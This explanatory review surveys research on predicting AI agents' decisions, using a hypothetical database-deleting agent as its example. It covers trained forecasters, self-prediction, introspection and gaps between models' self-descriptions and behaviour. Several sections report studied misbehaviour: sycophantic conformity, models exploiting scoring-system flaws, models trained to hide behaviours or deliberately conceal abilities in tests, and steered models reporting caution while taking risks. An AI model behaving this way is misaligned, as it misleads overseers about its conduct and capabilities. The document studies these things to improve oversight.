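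To find out which parts the forecaster needed, the team trained versions with some missing. The full version's scores differ slightly from those above because they come from a different training run.

| Rank correlation | Rerun consistency | Counterfactual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.568 | 0.723 |
| No reasoning text | 0.316 | 0.714 |
| Prompt only | 0.348 | 0.567 |
| Random starting weights | 0.477 | 0.534 |
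| OLMo's weights fixed, only the added network trained | 0.475 | 0.245 |

Levy and colleagues conclude that strong results require starting from the original model's weights and retraining the whole network. Starting from OLMo's weights was clearly better than starting from random ones. But the team didn't try the weights of another trained language model, so the benefit could come from general language ability rather than anything specific to OLMo.

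The reasoning text mattered a great deal for rerun consistency, but leaving it out lowered the correlation for sensitivity only from 0.723 to 0.714. The prompt alone gave 0.567, so the forecaster could apparently learn much of the ranking from which kinds of statement usually affect an answer. The version with fixed weights, which is the closest to a probe, reached 0.475 on rerun consistency. OLMo's activations therefore already contained useful information, though retraining the network extracted more of it.

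### How both results can be true

The trained copy received the same prompt, reasoning and answer for each run as GPT-5.4, and computed its own activations from that text. Its advantage was that it had learned from thousands of examples what OLMo did when someone ran it again or removed part of its prompt. The tools in the CHIVE study had learned to reconstruct activations or answer questions about them, but their training didn't reward correct forecasts, so Opus had to work out what their outputs implied about an edited prompt.

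Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the outcomes of CHIVE's experiments, with similar success. They showed Qwen3-8B one of its own transcripts and trained it to answer yes or no to whether a certain edit would change its behaviour. They did the same with a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, using experiments that the larger model had designed. After training on roughly 40,000 claims each, both models improved substantially on new cases and came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker and less consistent results.

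The models also improved on a task they hadn't been trained on. In one version, a user describes a quarrel, says who they think was at fault and asks the model to judge. The researchers then asked the model whether it would have given a different verdict without the user's opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes. After training, it said yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and in 9% of cases where it hadn't. The figures for Opus were 67% and 12%. The larger Qwen model still said yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict.

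This success doesn't seem to depend on privileged access. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen likewise predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. If this also holds for the forecasts in Levy and colleagues' study, another language model of similar ability could replace the copy of OLMo.

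To find out whether activations improve forecasts, researchers would have to train two forecasters on the same outcomes and give only one of them the activations. Bai describes a comparison close to this, in which two forecasters were trained to answer questions about a story before Qwen 2.5 7B wrote it. One was a version of the same model that used only the prompt, and the other was an activation oracle that used activations from the prompt. They were about equally accurate. The result may be different for a choice between two actions, because stories leave a lot open.

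Like probes, forecasters that learn from outcomes can fail on unfamiliar cases. When Levy and colleagues trained one on fact-checking and mathematics and tested it on logic puzzles, its correlation with rerun consistency was 0.005. Further training on logic puzzles raised this to 0.438. To train such a forecaster for the database agent, engineers would first have to rerun many sessions like the ones they want to forecast, so they would save computation only on later sessions.

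## Asking a model what it would do

Engineers who want to train a forecaster on an agent's behaviour first have to rerun the agent many times. Asking the agent what it would do takes much less compute. They could show it a transcript from the server and ask whether it would delete the database in that situation or check with the user. They can test this self-prediction by running the agent on the same transcript.

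An agent can correctly say what it would do without having any special knowledge of itself. Most programmers could guess that a coding agent will leave a database named "production" alone. Researchers therefore test for privileged access by comparing a model's predictions about itself with those of an equally informed outsider.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, devised a test for privileged access that later studies have built on. Two different models, M1 and M2, train on the same record of M1's behaviour, then predict what M1 will do on new prompts. If M1 predicts better, the difference can't come from the record, because M2 trained on it too.

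The researchers asked about a property of M1's output, since a model asked for the output itself could ignore the question and just respond to the prompt. For example, they might quote the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and ask for the second character of M1's completion. If M1 would complete the sentence with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They also asked whether M1 would name an even number, or choose the option that makes more money. The models had to reply without reasoning first. The researchers then gave M1 the original prompt in a separate conversation, at temperature 0, to see what it did.

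Without training, models predicted their own behavior about as accurately as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. These figures come from datasets the models had not trained on, though they tested the same kinds of property as the training data.

| Model whose behaviour they predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
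|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why it did worse than Llama at predicting Llama. A lack of data doesn't explain it either, because in a separate analysis GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. However, the older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

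The training examples gave only M1's most likely answer, but M1 also learned something about how likely its other answers were. On a task that involved naming animals, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points after it was trained on its own answers. GPT-4o, trained on the same answers, had a gap of 21.3 points. Llama improved less on other tasks.

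Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour to see whether its self-predictions would change too. They took a GPT-4o they had already trained to predict its own behaviour and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If GPT-4o had only memorized its old behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often.

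### Where the advantage disappeared

These successes all involved very short outputs. When the models had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Predicting whether an agent will delete a database after it reads logs and reasons for several pages is more like these tasks than like the one about Mount Fuji.

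The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to a user. In one test, Llama and GPT-4o predicted whether Llama would change its answer if the user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o, which was trained on Llama's record, was right 76.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The record of Llama's behaviour was therefore useful for prediction, but just as useful to GPT-4o as to Llama. Engineers are more likely to want this kind of forecast than a forecast of a word's second letter.

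Training the models to predict their own behavior didn't consistently improve their performance on other tests of self-knowledge, such as coordinating with a copy of themselves. Binder and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks have no practical use, because anyone can find out what a model does with a prompt by running the model on it.

### Whether a model is just most similar to itself

Suppose that every model, when asked what some model would answer, gives its own answer. GPT-4o would then predict Llama's answers correctly only when the two agree, while Llama would always predict them correctly. Training GPT-4o on Llama's past answers might correct only some of its errors. Llama would then predict its own answers better than GPT-4o does, merely because no other model is as similar to Llama.

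Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raised this objection and tested it on 21 open models. Some were near twins that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. If a model has privileged access, it should predict itself better than it predicts its twin.

The researchers needed something a model could report that they could also measure directly, and they chose grammar. For a pair of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", the model's direct preference is

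log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence. They then asked the model which sentence was better English, and measured how much more probable it made one reply than the other. For every pair of models A and B, they calculated how closely A's replies followed B's direct preferences across 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed.

Model A's replies followed model B's preferences more closely the more alike the two models were. Once the researchers accounted for similarity, it made no further difference whether A and B were the same model. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result. The models were fairly good at both tasks, so they had understood the questions. But their replies often disagreed with their own direct preferences, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and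 1 is full agreement.

This doesn't refute the earlier result, because Song and colleagues didn't train the models in self-prediction, and the models in the earlier study also did poorly before such training. A more direct test would be to train a near twin of M1 on M1's record and check whether it still predicted M1's behavior less accurately than M1 did.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) came close to that in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to describe what directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B represent. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B generally did this better than other models, including more capable ones. Models more similar to Llama-3.1-8B also tended to do better, as we would expect if the objection is right. Models with activation lists of a different length were at a further disadvantage because they needed an added layer to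 convert Llama's lists into their own format.

In another of their tasks, which is closer to forecasting a decision, a model answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint, and the trained model must predict whether the answer would change without the hint. Qwen3-8B was better than Llama at predicting both models. Each model still predicted itself better than it predicted the other, which Li and colleagues count as evidence of privileged access. But Llama would fail the test that compares M1 with M2, because Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself. Karvonen and colleagues' trained self-predictors had no advantage over an outsider either.

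Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and attributes this to each model's access to the concepts it has learned. But he doesn't think the results show that a model is aware of its own processing, so he prefers to call the ability self-modelling and keep "introspection" for access to internal states.

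Whichever name is right, a forecaster needs to know whether a similar model would predict the agent's decisions as well as the agent does. If it would, the engineers gain nothing by asking the agent itself and could instead ask a copy they had trained for the purpose.

### Guessing one's own temperature

Researchers disagree about what a model must do to count as introspecting. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan proposed that a self-report is introspective if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. As an example, they described a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from the sentence whether its sampling temperature was high or low.

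Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too generous. Someone who learns from a thermometer that they have a fever knows something true about their own body, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. The researchers propose that a process should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

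They repeated the elephant test with two GPT and two Gemini models, at temperatures from 0 to 2. This time, they asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. In a second experiment, each model judged its own sentences and those of the other models. The judgements were no better than guessing, and models were no more accurate on their own sentences than on others'.

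The experiment shows how a plausible self-report can depend entirely on text that everyone can see. But it is weak evidence about self-predictions, because the network never receives the temperature setting and so has no internal record of it to inspect. An agent's decision about a database, by contrast, does depend on what its network computes.

### Models with no practice at predicting themselves

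*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) reports that more recent models predict themselves better than other models predict them, even without special training. The tasks include predicting a particular word of a response, recognizing which of several similar prompts produced a text, and guessing a secret word from the model's own clues. If models had no real advantage on themselves, an average difference in scores as large as the one found would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

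The outsiders in this comparison had no record of the behaviour they were predicting, so they had less information than the model. The study also didn't test whether a very similar model could predict that behaviour as well as the model itself. The result shows that models predict their own behaviour better than less informed outsiders do, which is a weaker claim than privileged access.

One of their experiments resembles the database agent's situation. The team generated 750 ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and kept the 196 on which three other models clearly disagreed. They had the model reason through each dilemma ten times and averaged the probabilities it gave to each action. Without letting it reason first, they also asked it either to state its probabilities or to predict what it would conclude after reasoning.

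GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its eventual conclusions than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour before it reasons. But asking for a prediction may simply have made the model process the dilemma more thoroughly. In another model, Qwen3-32B, they found that this request spread attention over more of the text, which they suggest produces a broader analysis, similar to what reasoning would produce. If so, the predictions improved because the model analysed the dilemma better, which requires no self-knowledge. They could have tested this by asking a second model to predict GPT-5.2's conclusions in the same way.

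### What a model's explanations are worth to a forecaster

Engineers can also ask an agent to explain a decision it has made, then use the explanation to predict the next one themselves. Suppose the agent deleted a database and explained that nobody had opened it for months. They might then expect it to ask before deleting a similar database that somebody opened yesterday.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much such explanations help. Their questions came mostly from tables of real data, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to resign. A model answered one question and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a second question that differed in at most two details, once with the explanation and once without. The measure, called normalized simulatability gain, is

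NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%, because they removed 30% of the errors. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations misled the observers.

All 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had a positive gain, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. Accuracy itself rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The gain also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% for questions about diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

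Mayne and colleagues tested for privileged access by replacing each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
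| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Most of the benefit was therefore available to an outside model that knew only one of the model's answers. The remaining benefit was small but consistent. For most families, it could come from the model's access to its own reasoning text, but the Gemma models don't write any and still had an advantage. It could also come from the similarity between the predictor and the model being predicted, since the outside models all came from other families and had no record of the model's other decisions.

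Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

Randomness in the models' answers explains part of the shortfall. The researchers reran two models many times to estimate the highest gain any observer could reach. For Qwen3-32B, this limit was 77.8%, compared with an actual gain of 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, it was 91.0%, compared with 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's.

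The engineers could also use explanations to learn what would have changed the decision, but Mayne and others reported in 2025 that models incorrectly predict which changes to an input would flip their own decisions. If the database agent writes that it would have asked had the files been newer, the engineers would be wise to test this by rerunning it with newer files.

### Reporting how much each factor counts

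An agent may weigh several factors in a decision, such as a database's age, its size and the remaining disk space. If it could accurately report how much weight it gave each one, engineers could calculate its choices in new cases. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this, using preferences the researchers had created.

They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five respects, including size and ceiling height. The researchers drew five weights at random for each character, and the character always preferred the option with the higher score,

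ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅,

where each ω is a weight and each o is the option's value on that attribute. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. Afterwards, the researchers estimated the weights the models were really using from new choices, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
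|---|---|---|
| Original models, which had not seen the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the characters' preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice at reporting weights for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the researchers had not taught, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences the researchers had not taught, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' reports had almost no relation to the new weights, so the trained models weren't relying on common sense about flats. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, so a forecaster who relied on them would often get close choices wrong. With practice, the reports accounted for about 55%, and the improvement carried over to preferences the models already had.

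The experiment didn't compare the models with an outsider who had the same record, but such an outsider could probably do better than the untrained reports. Anyone with the training choices could estimate the randomly drawn weights by ordinary statistics, and those weights had a correlation of 0.84 with the weights GPT-4o actually used. The reports would be more useful for preferences that nobody has a record of.

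### Three ways to get the answer right

A model can predict its own decision correctly by simulating it, by recalling something it has learned about itself, or by monitoring what its network is computing. The experiments rarely show which of these happened.

Binder and colleagues suspect that models predict their own behavior by simulating it. When a model is asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", some of its layers may compute "Fuji" as if it were completing the sentence, and later layers may then pick out the second letter. This would explain why self-prediction failed for film reviews, since the network can't compose a whole review before it produces the first token of its reply. It would also explain how a model trained only on its most likely answers could predict the probabilities of the others.

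An agent can also say what it would do from recall, without simulating the decision. It may have learned from its training that it asks before deleting anything, and repeat this when someone asks. Models can also pick up such facts from examples that never state them. Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer 500 questions with arbitrary words. The model then got better at stating what its first or second word would be, although no example had asked about this. Plunkett and colleagues likewise leave open whether their models introspected, or whether training on the choices had also taught them to describe the weights behind those choices correctly.

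This possibility weakens the evidence from the experiment in which GPT-4o's behaviour changed. If training on choices can also update what a model reports about itself, the second round of training may have changed GPT-4o's behaviour and its self-predictions together. The new self-predictions therefore may not rule out memory, even though nobody had told GPT-4o about its new behaviour.

Monitoring means that a report depends on the model's current activations. Lindsey, at Anthropic, tested for this by steering a model towards a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, before they had written anything that could have revealed it.

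In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for calling this introspection. The task must require privileged access, so nobody should be able to solve it from the input alone. The report must also come from second-order computation, meaning that the network represents something about its own states, such as the fact that something has altered them. They accept that Binder and colleagues' result meets the first condition, but simulation would produce it without second-order computation.

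Singh and colleagues then re-examined experiments that seemed to show monitoring. In one, models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well, and when Singh and colleagues made the labels unrelated to the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. In another experiment, the researchers used the prompt to push four open models towards a concept, without touching the activations. The models still often reported an injection, so they may have detected only that something was unusual. The researchers could not run this test on the Claude models Lindsey had used.

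A forecaster doesn't need second-order computation, because a correct answer is equally useful whether the model reached it by simulation or introspection. How the model reaches its answer matters more when the situation is new. Suppose the engineers move the database agent to a server where deleting a database also erases its backups, a situation unlike any in its training. If the agent relies on recalling that it asks before deleting, its prediction will be right only if that habit holds on the new server.

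Simulation could still work, because the same weights would produce both the prediction and the decision. But the engineers would have to describe the server in enough detail, and the decision would have to be one the agent makes almost immediately. If the agent would normally write 2,000 tokens of reasoning first, a quick reply can't reproduce that reasoning. Letting it reason before it replies would take nearly as much computation as a trial run.

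Monitoring doesn't depend on past cases, but it can't be used to predict what the agent will decide in a situation it hasn't reached, because the computation that will produce the decision hasn't begun. Monitoring could help only once the agent is on the new server and processing the real request.

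## Why a model's description of itself often misses its conduct

A self-prediction covers one situation, and engineers often can't list all the situations an agent will meet. They could instead ask the agent about its general habits, such as whether it checks with users before doing something it can't undo. An accurate answer would help them forecast many decisions. In most studies, however, models' descriptions of their own habits have corresponded only weakly to their behaviour. The clearest exceptions involve narrow questions, and in some of those cases asking the question influenced what the model did next.

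### How the studies work

Researchers compare a model's description of itself with its behaviour using a method from personality psychology. They ask the model to rate how well each of a series of statements describes it, for example from 1 to 5, and average its ratings for each trait. They then set it tasks in which the trait should show, score its behaviour, and calculate the correlation r between the two scores. The square of r is the share of the variation in behaviour that the questionnaire accounts for, so if r is 0.2, the questionnaire accounts for only 4%.

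A correlation across models shows whether the questionnaire ranks agents correctly by caution, but not whether their descriptions are accurate. Suppose three agents report that they delete databases without asking in 10%, 20% and 30% of cases, but do so in 50%, 60% and 70%. The correlation is perfect, although every agent is wrong by 40 percentage points. Engineers who have already chosen an agent need to know whether its behaviour changes when its answers do, which requires measuring the correlation within that one model.

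Questionnaires are also limited in how well they predict what people do. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the correlation between broad personality traits and particular actions rarely exceeds 0.20. People's stated intentions to do a particular thing predict behavior better, with a correlation of about 0.47.

### A questionnaire written for language models

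Many earlier studies gave models questionnaires designed for people, so a poor result could simply have meant that human personality traits don't suit language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, avoided this problem with 300 new items about habits that vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The answers were very consistent and fell into five groups, which Contreras treated as traits.

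Contreras measured behaviour by having each model respond five times to each of 20 ordinary prompts. Three judge models rated all 2,500 responses on the same five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

| Trait | Correlation of self-reports with human ratings | Correlation of judge models' ratings with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user, engages) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
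| Deference (keeps to the request, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses ambiguous requests) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers, preambles and offers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The human ratings were noisy, which lowers their correlation with any other measure. If their reliability is ρ (the correlation between scores from two halves of the data, adjusted for the halves' smaller size), no other measure can be expected to correlate with them more strongly than √ρ. For verbosity, ρ was 0.31, so the limit was 0.56, and the self-reports' correlation was 71% of that. For guardedness, the limit was 0.79 but the correlation was slightly negative, so noise doesn't explain that failure.

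Even the result for verbosity is uncertain. With only 25 models, the true correlation could plausibly be between −0.18 and 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also had almost no correlation (0.12) with the number of words a model wrote.

Guardedness is the trait closest to what the database agent's engineers want to know. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but human raters placed it slightly above average. Contreras suspects that training teaches models to describe themselves as good assistants without making their behaviour match. People's self-descriptions agree best with others' impressions when a trait is easy to observe and carries little praise or blame. Verbosity fits that pattern. Guardedness is also easy to observe, but developers care a lot about caution, so training may have had a stronger effect on what models say about it. Separately, models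 may slant their answers because they expect consequences.

The form of the question also mattered. Some items asked for a rating, while others described a scenario and offered four responses. Both kinds were meant to cover the same habits, but how the models ranked on one was unrelated to how they ranked on the other, with an average correlation of −0.07.

Self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings and at 0.18 with human ratings of the same behaviour. The difference was barely statistically significant, in a single test. Anyone who checked the questionnaire only against other language models would have concluded that it worked.

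### What agents report about their working habits

That study used chatbots without tools. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed agents that could search the web, run code and question a simulated user. Each agent attempted 86 everyday tasks three times, and a judge model classified every run on 23 habits. One habit, similar to the database agent's decision, was whether the agent asked the user questions before its first answer, afterwards, at both points or never.

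Fourteen of the models then answered a multiple-choice question about each habit ten times, with the options in a different order each time. The option a model chose most often matched its most common behaviour in 50.9% of cases, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 8 of the 23 habits and GPT-5.6 Terra about 16.

The models did have stable habits to report. When the researchers profiled a model's behaviour on half of the tasks, the most similar profile from the other half belonged to the same model about 90% of the time. A log of an agent's work on other tasks therefore contains information about its habits that is often missing from its self-descriptions.

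The study also didn't compare the models' guesses about themselves with an outsider's guesses, so it doesn't test for privileged access. The models behaved fairly similarly, and someone who had watched only the other models could perhaps have guessed a model's habits as well as the model did.

### Scenarios made from the questionnaire

A questionnaire and a task can give different results because they measure different things. Someone who agrees with the statement "I think before acting" might have exams in mind, and still buy a holiday on impulse. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out this explanation by deriving the test scenarios from the questionnaire statements.

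Researchers started with 260 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They kept the 155 that could apply to advice and reworded them as claims about what the model recommends. A language model then turned each statement into 16 requests for advice, each with one course of action that fits the statement and one that contradicts it. Three people checked every request, and 2,262 remained. In one request, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the human participants preferred to wait, while Grok 4 recommended booking.

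To compare the models' recommendations with their self-reports, the researchers used only requests on which fewer than 70% of people agreed. If nearly everyone prefers one action, a model may recommend it because it is plainly better in that case, whatever the model's general tendency. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

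That contrast is weaker evidence against the self-reports than it seems, because the midpoint of a rating scale need not correspond to recommending each action half the time. A model could generally advise caution and still recommend acting quickly in dilemmas written so that waiting has bad consequences. But the self-reports also often failed to show which models were more impulsive, empathetic or assertive than others. Within single models, stronger agreement with a statement didn't reliably go with more advice that fitted it, and for several traits the relationship was negative. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since a model asked about the same dilemma repeatedly nearly always gave the same recommendation.

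### Narrower questions

Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that earlier questionnaires had been too general. They compared a standard personality questionnaire with one based on the theory of planned behaviour, which psychologists use to predict a specific action from a person's intentions and attitudes. A general item might ask whether the model is cautious, while a specific one asks whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in the card game it is about to play.

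Researchers tested 11 models on four tasks: a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of whether the model conforms to other people's answers, a test of whether its stated confidence is honest, and a test of stereotyped associations. For each model, they varied the temperature, the random seed, the system prompt and the version of the questionnaire, and calculated the correlation across the resulting 54 conditions.

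When the questionnaire and the task were part of the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation with behaviour of 0.40 excluding the test of stereotypes, and 0.25 including it. The first figure is within the range found for people. The general questionnaire predicted almost nothing on the other three tasks, where its correlations were at most 0.07. The comparison with people is loose, because the human correlations are across different individuals, while these are across different settings of one model.

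### Why the conversations have to be separate

When a model answers a questionnaire and then performs a task in the same conversation, its answers are part of its input for the task, and it may act consistently with them merely for that reason. The questions can also act as hints. For instance, models asked to evaluate a way of playing the card game tended to adopt it. Either effect would produce a correlation between answers and behaviour even if the model had no lasting tendency to behave that way.

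Running the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations removes both effects. Any remaining correlation must come from the model's weights and the settings for that condition, which the conversations still share. The last two columns of the table show how closely a model's self-reports and behaviour in the shared conversation matched those in separate ones.

| Task | r, same conversation | r, separate conversations | Consistency of self-reports | Consistency of behaviour |
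|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Conformity (sycophancy) | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the correlation disappeared because the behaviour changed. The models gave fairly similar answers in both set-ups, but how much they conformed depended on whether those answers were in the conversation. In one large Qwen model, the conditions that produced the most conformity in one set-up produced the least in the other.

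On the test of stereotypes, the behaviour was almost identical in both set-ups. The more firmly a model stated that it would avoid bias, the more stereotyped its responses were. This was the strongest correlation in the separate conversations, and a dependable negative correlation is as useful to a forecaster as a positive one. But a forecaster would have to measure the behaviour before knowing to reverse the answers, and might then no longer need the questionnaire.

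The averages also hide large differences between models. With all four tasks combined, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behavior when the two were measured in separate conversations. Giving the models characters to play made their self-reports more consistent in most cases but didn't restore the correlation for any of the other nine. An instruction to be a cautious database administrator might therefore change how an agent describes itself more than what it does.

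These results suggest that the engineers should describe the server, the nearly full disk and the unused database to the database agent, and ask whether it intends to check with the user before deleting anything. A general question such as "Are you careful?" is unlikely to help. They should use the system prompt the agent will have at work, but ask in a separate conversation, because an agent that has just promised to check may do so only because of the promise. The agent's answer is more likely to match what it does if training has given it a firm habit of checking. If the decision depends mainly on how hard the user pushes, the study of sycophancy gives little reason to trust the answer.

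### One disposition or two

If a single disposition produced both a model's self-reports and its behaviour, changing that disposition inside the network should change both. Many of the same researchers tested this by steering four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*). The models played two games, turning over cards in one and pumping up a balloon in the other, where going further earns more but risks a loss. They also answered one questionnaire about risky activities and one about general personality, always separately from the games.

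The team built directions from four kinds of material and added each to the activations during both the games and the questionnaires. The table shows the median effects, measured in standard deviations of the effects of random directions. The team disregarded anything below about 3.5.

| Source of the direction | Effect on risks taken | Effect on self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
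| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the game | 6.2 | 33.4 (risky activities), 6.9 (personality) |
| Descriptions of people who like or avoid risk | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions derived from descriptions of a risk-loving person changed only what the models reported, and directions derived from the models' own choices changed only how they played. Directions derived from instructions changed both. But an instruction to turn over as many cards as possible also favours large numbers, whatever those numbers mean. When the team removed such surface cues from the instruction-derived directions, only 32% of their effect on behaviour remained.

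The directions that changed behaviour were almost at right angles to those that changed self-reports, so the team could combine them freely. Adding one of each moved behaviour and self-reports the same way in 91% of cases. Reversing the self-report direction moved them opposite ways in 77% of cases, so a steered model could report more caution while taking more risks.

This is evidence against a single disposition that governs both self-reports and choices, but "two dispositions" may also be too simple. A direction built from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so the experiment found no general appetite for risk behind the models' play. The self-reports looked more unified, since directions built from quite different descriptions overlapped and affected both questionnaires.

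The steering results show that self-reports and behaviour can diverge, but not that they usually do. Training could change both together, and the researchers cite earlier work in which models trained on risky choices came to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Self-reports and behaviour also seem to share some later processing, because the steering effects shrank much more when the researchers removed the relevant directions from activations throughout the network than when they removed them only from the steering vector. This shared processing may only be the steps needed to produce any numerical answer.

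### Training a model to report its habits

If training can link a model's reports to its conduct, developers could try to train for accurate reports directly. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to give each a known habit, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights that could be attached to any copy, to make each copy describe its own habit when asked. Because the same adapter had to work for every copy, it couldn't just store one answer. A second round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

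The team tested the adapter on 56 models from other research, each of which had a hidden behaviour and had been trained not to admit it. An investigating agent with ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 59% of the time using the adapter, compared with 53% using the next-best tool. Another model had learned dozens of habits that exploit flaws in an automatic scoring system. It described 16 of 52 with the adapter and only two without it, and it never stated the aim that connected them.

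Much smaller adapters, including one that was just a single list of numbers added at one layer, also worked on another model. Shenoy and colleagues infer that the network already contained the information and that a small change was enough for the model to report it. They don't claim that the reports depend on privileged access.

The adapter does best with behaviours like those in its training. In one experiment with Qwen3-14B, an adapter described 64.4% of new behaviours from familiar categories but only about 10% of the behaviours in the 56 test models. It also does worse with behaviours the original model already had. For two hidden behaviours, the success rate was 22% and 26% when the researchers added them after training the adapter, and 8% and 10% when they were there from the start. Engineers would therefore learn more about what their fine-tuning had changed than about behaviours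 the model had from the beginning.

False alarms are common too. The adapter reported hidden abilities in 33.0% of its answers on two models that deliberately hid their abilities in tests, but also in 15.8% of its answers on similar models that didn't. If one model in ten hides its abilities and these rates hold, a single such answer raises the probability from 10% to only about 19%.

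## Whether an agent can predict a choice it is still making

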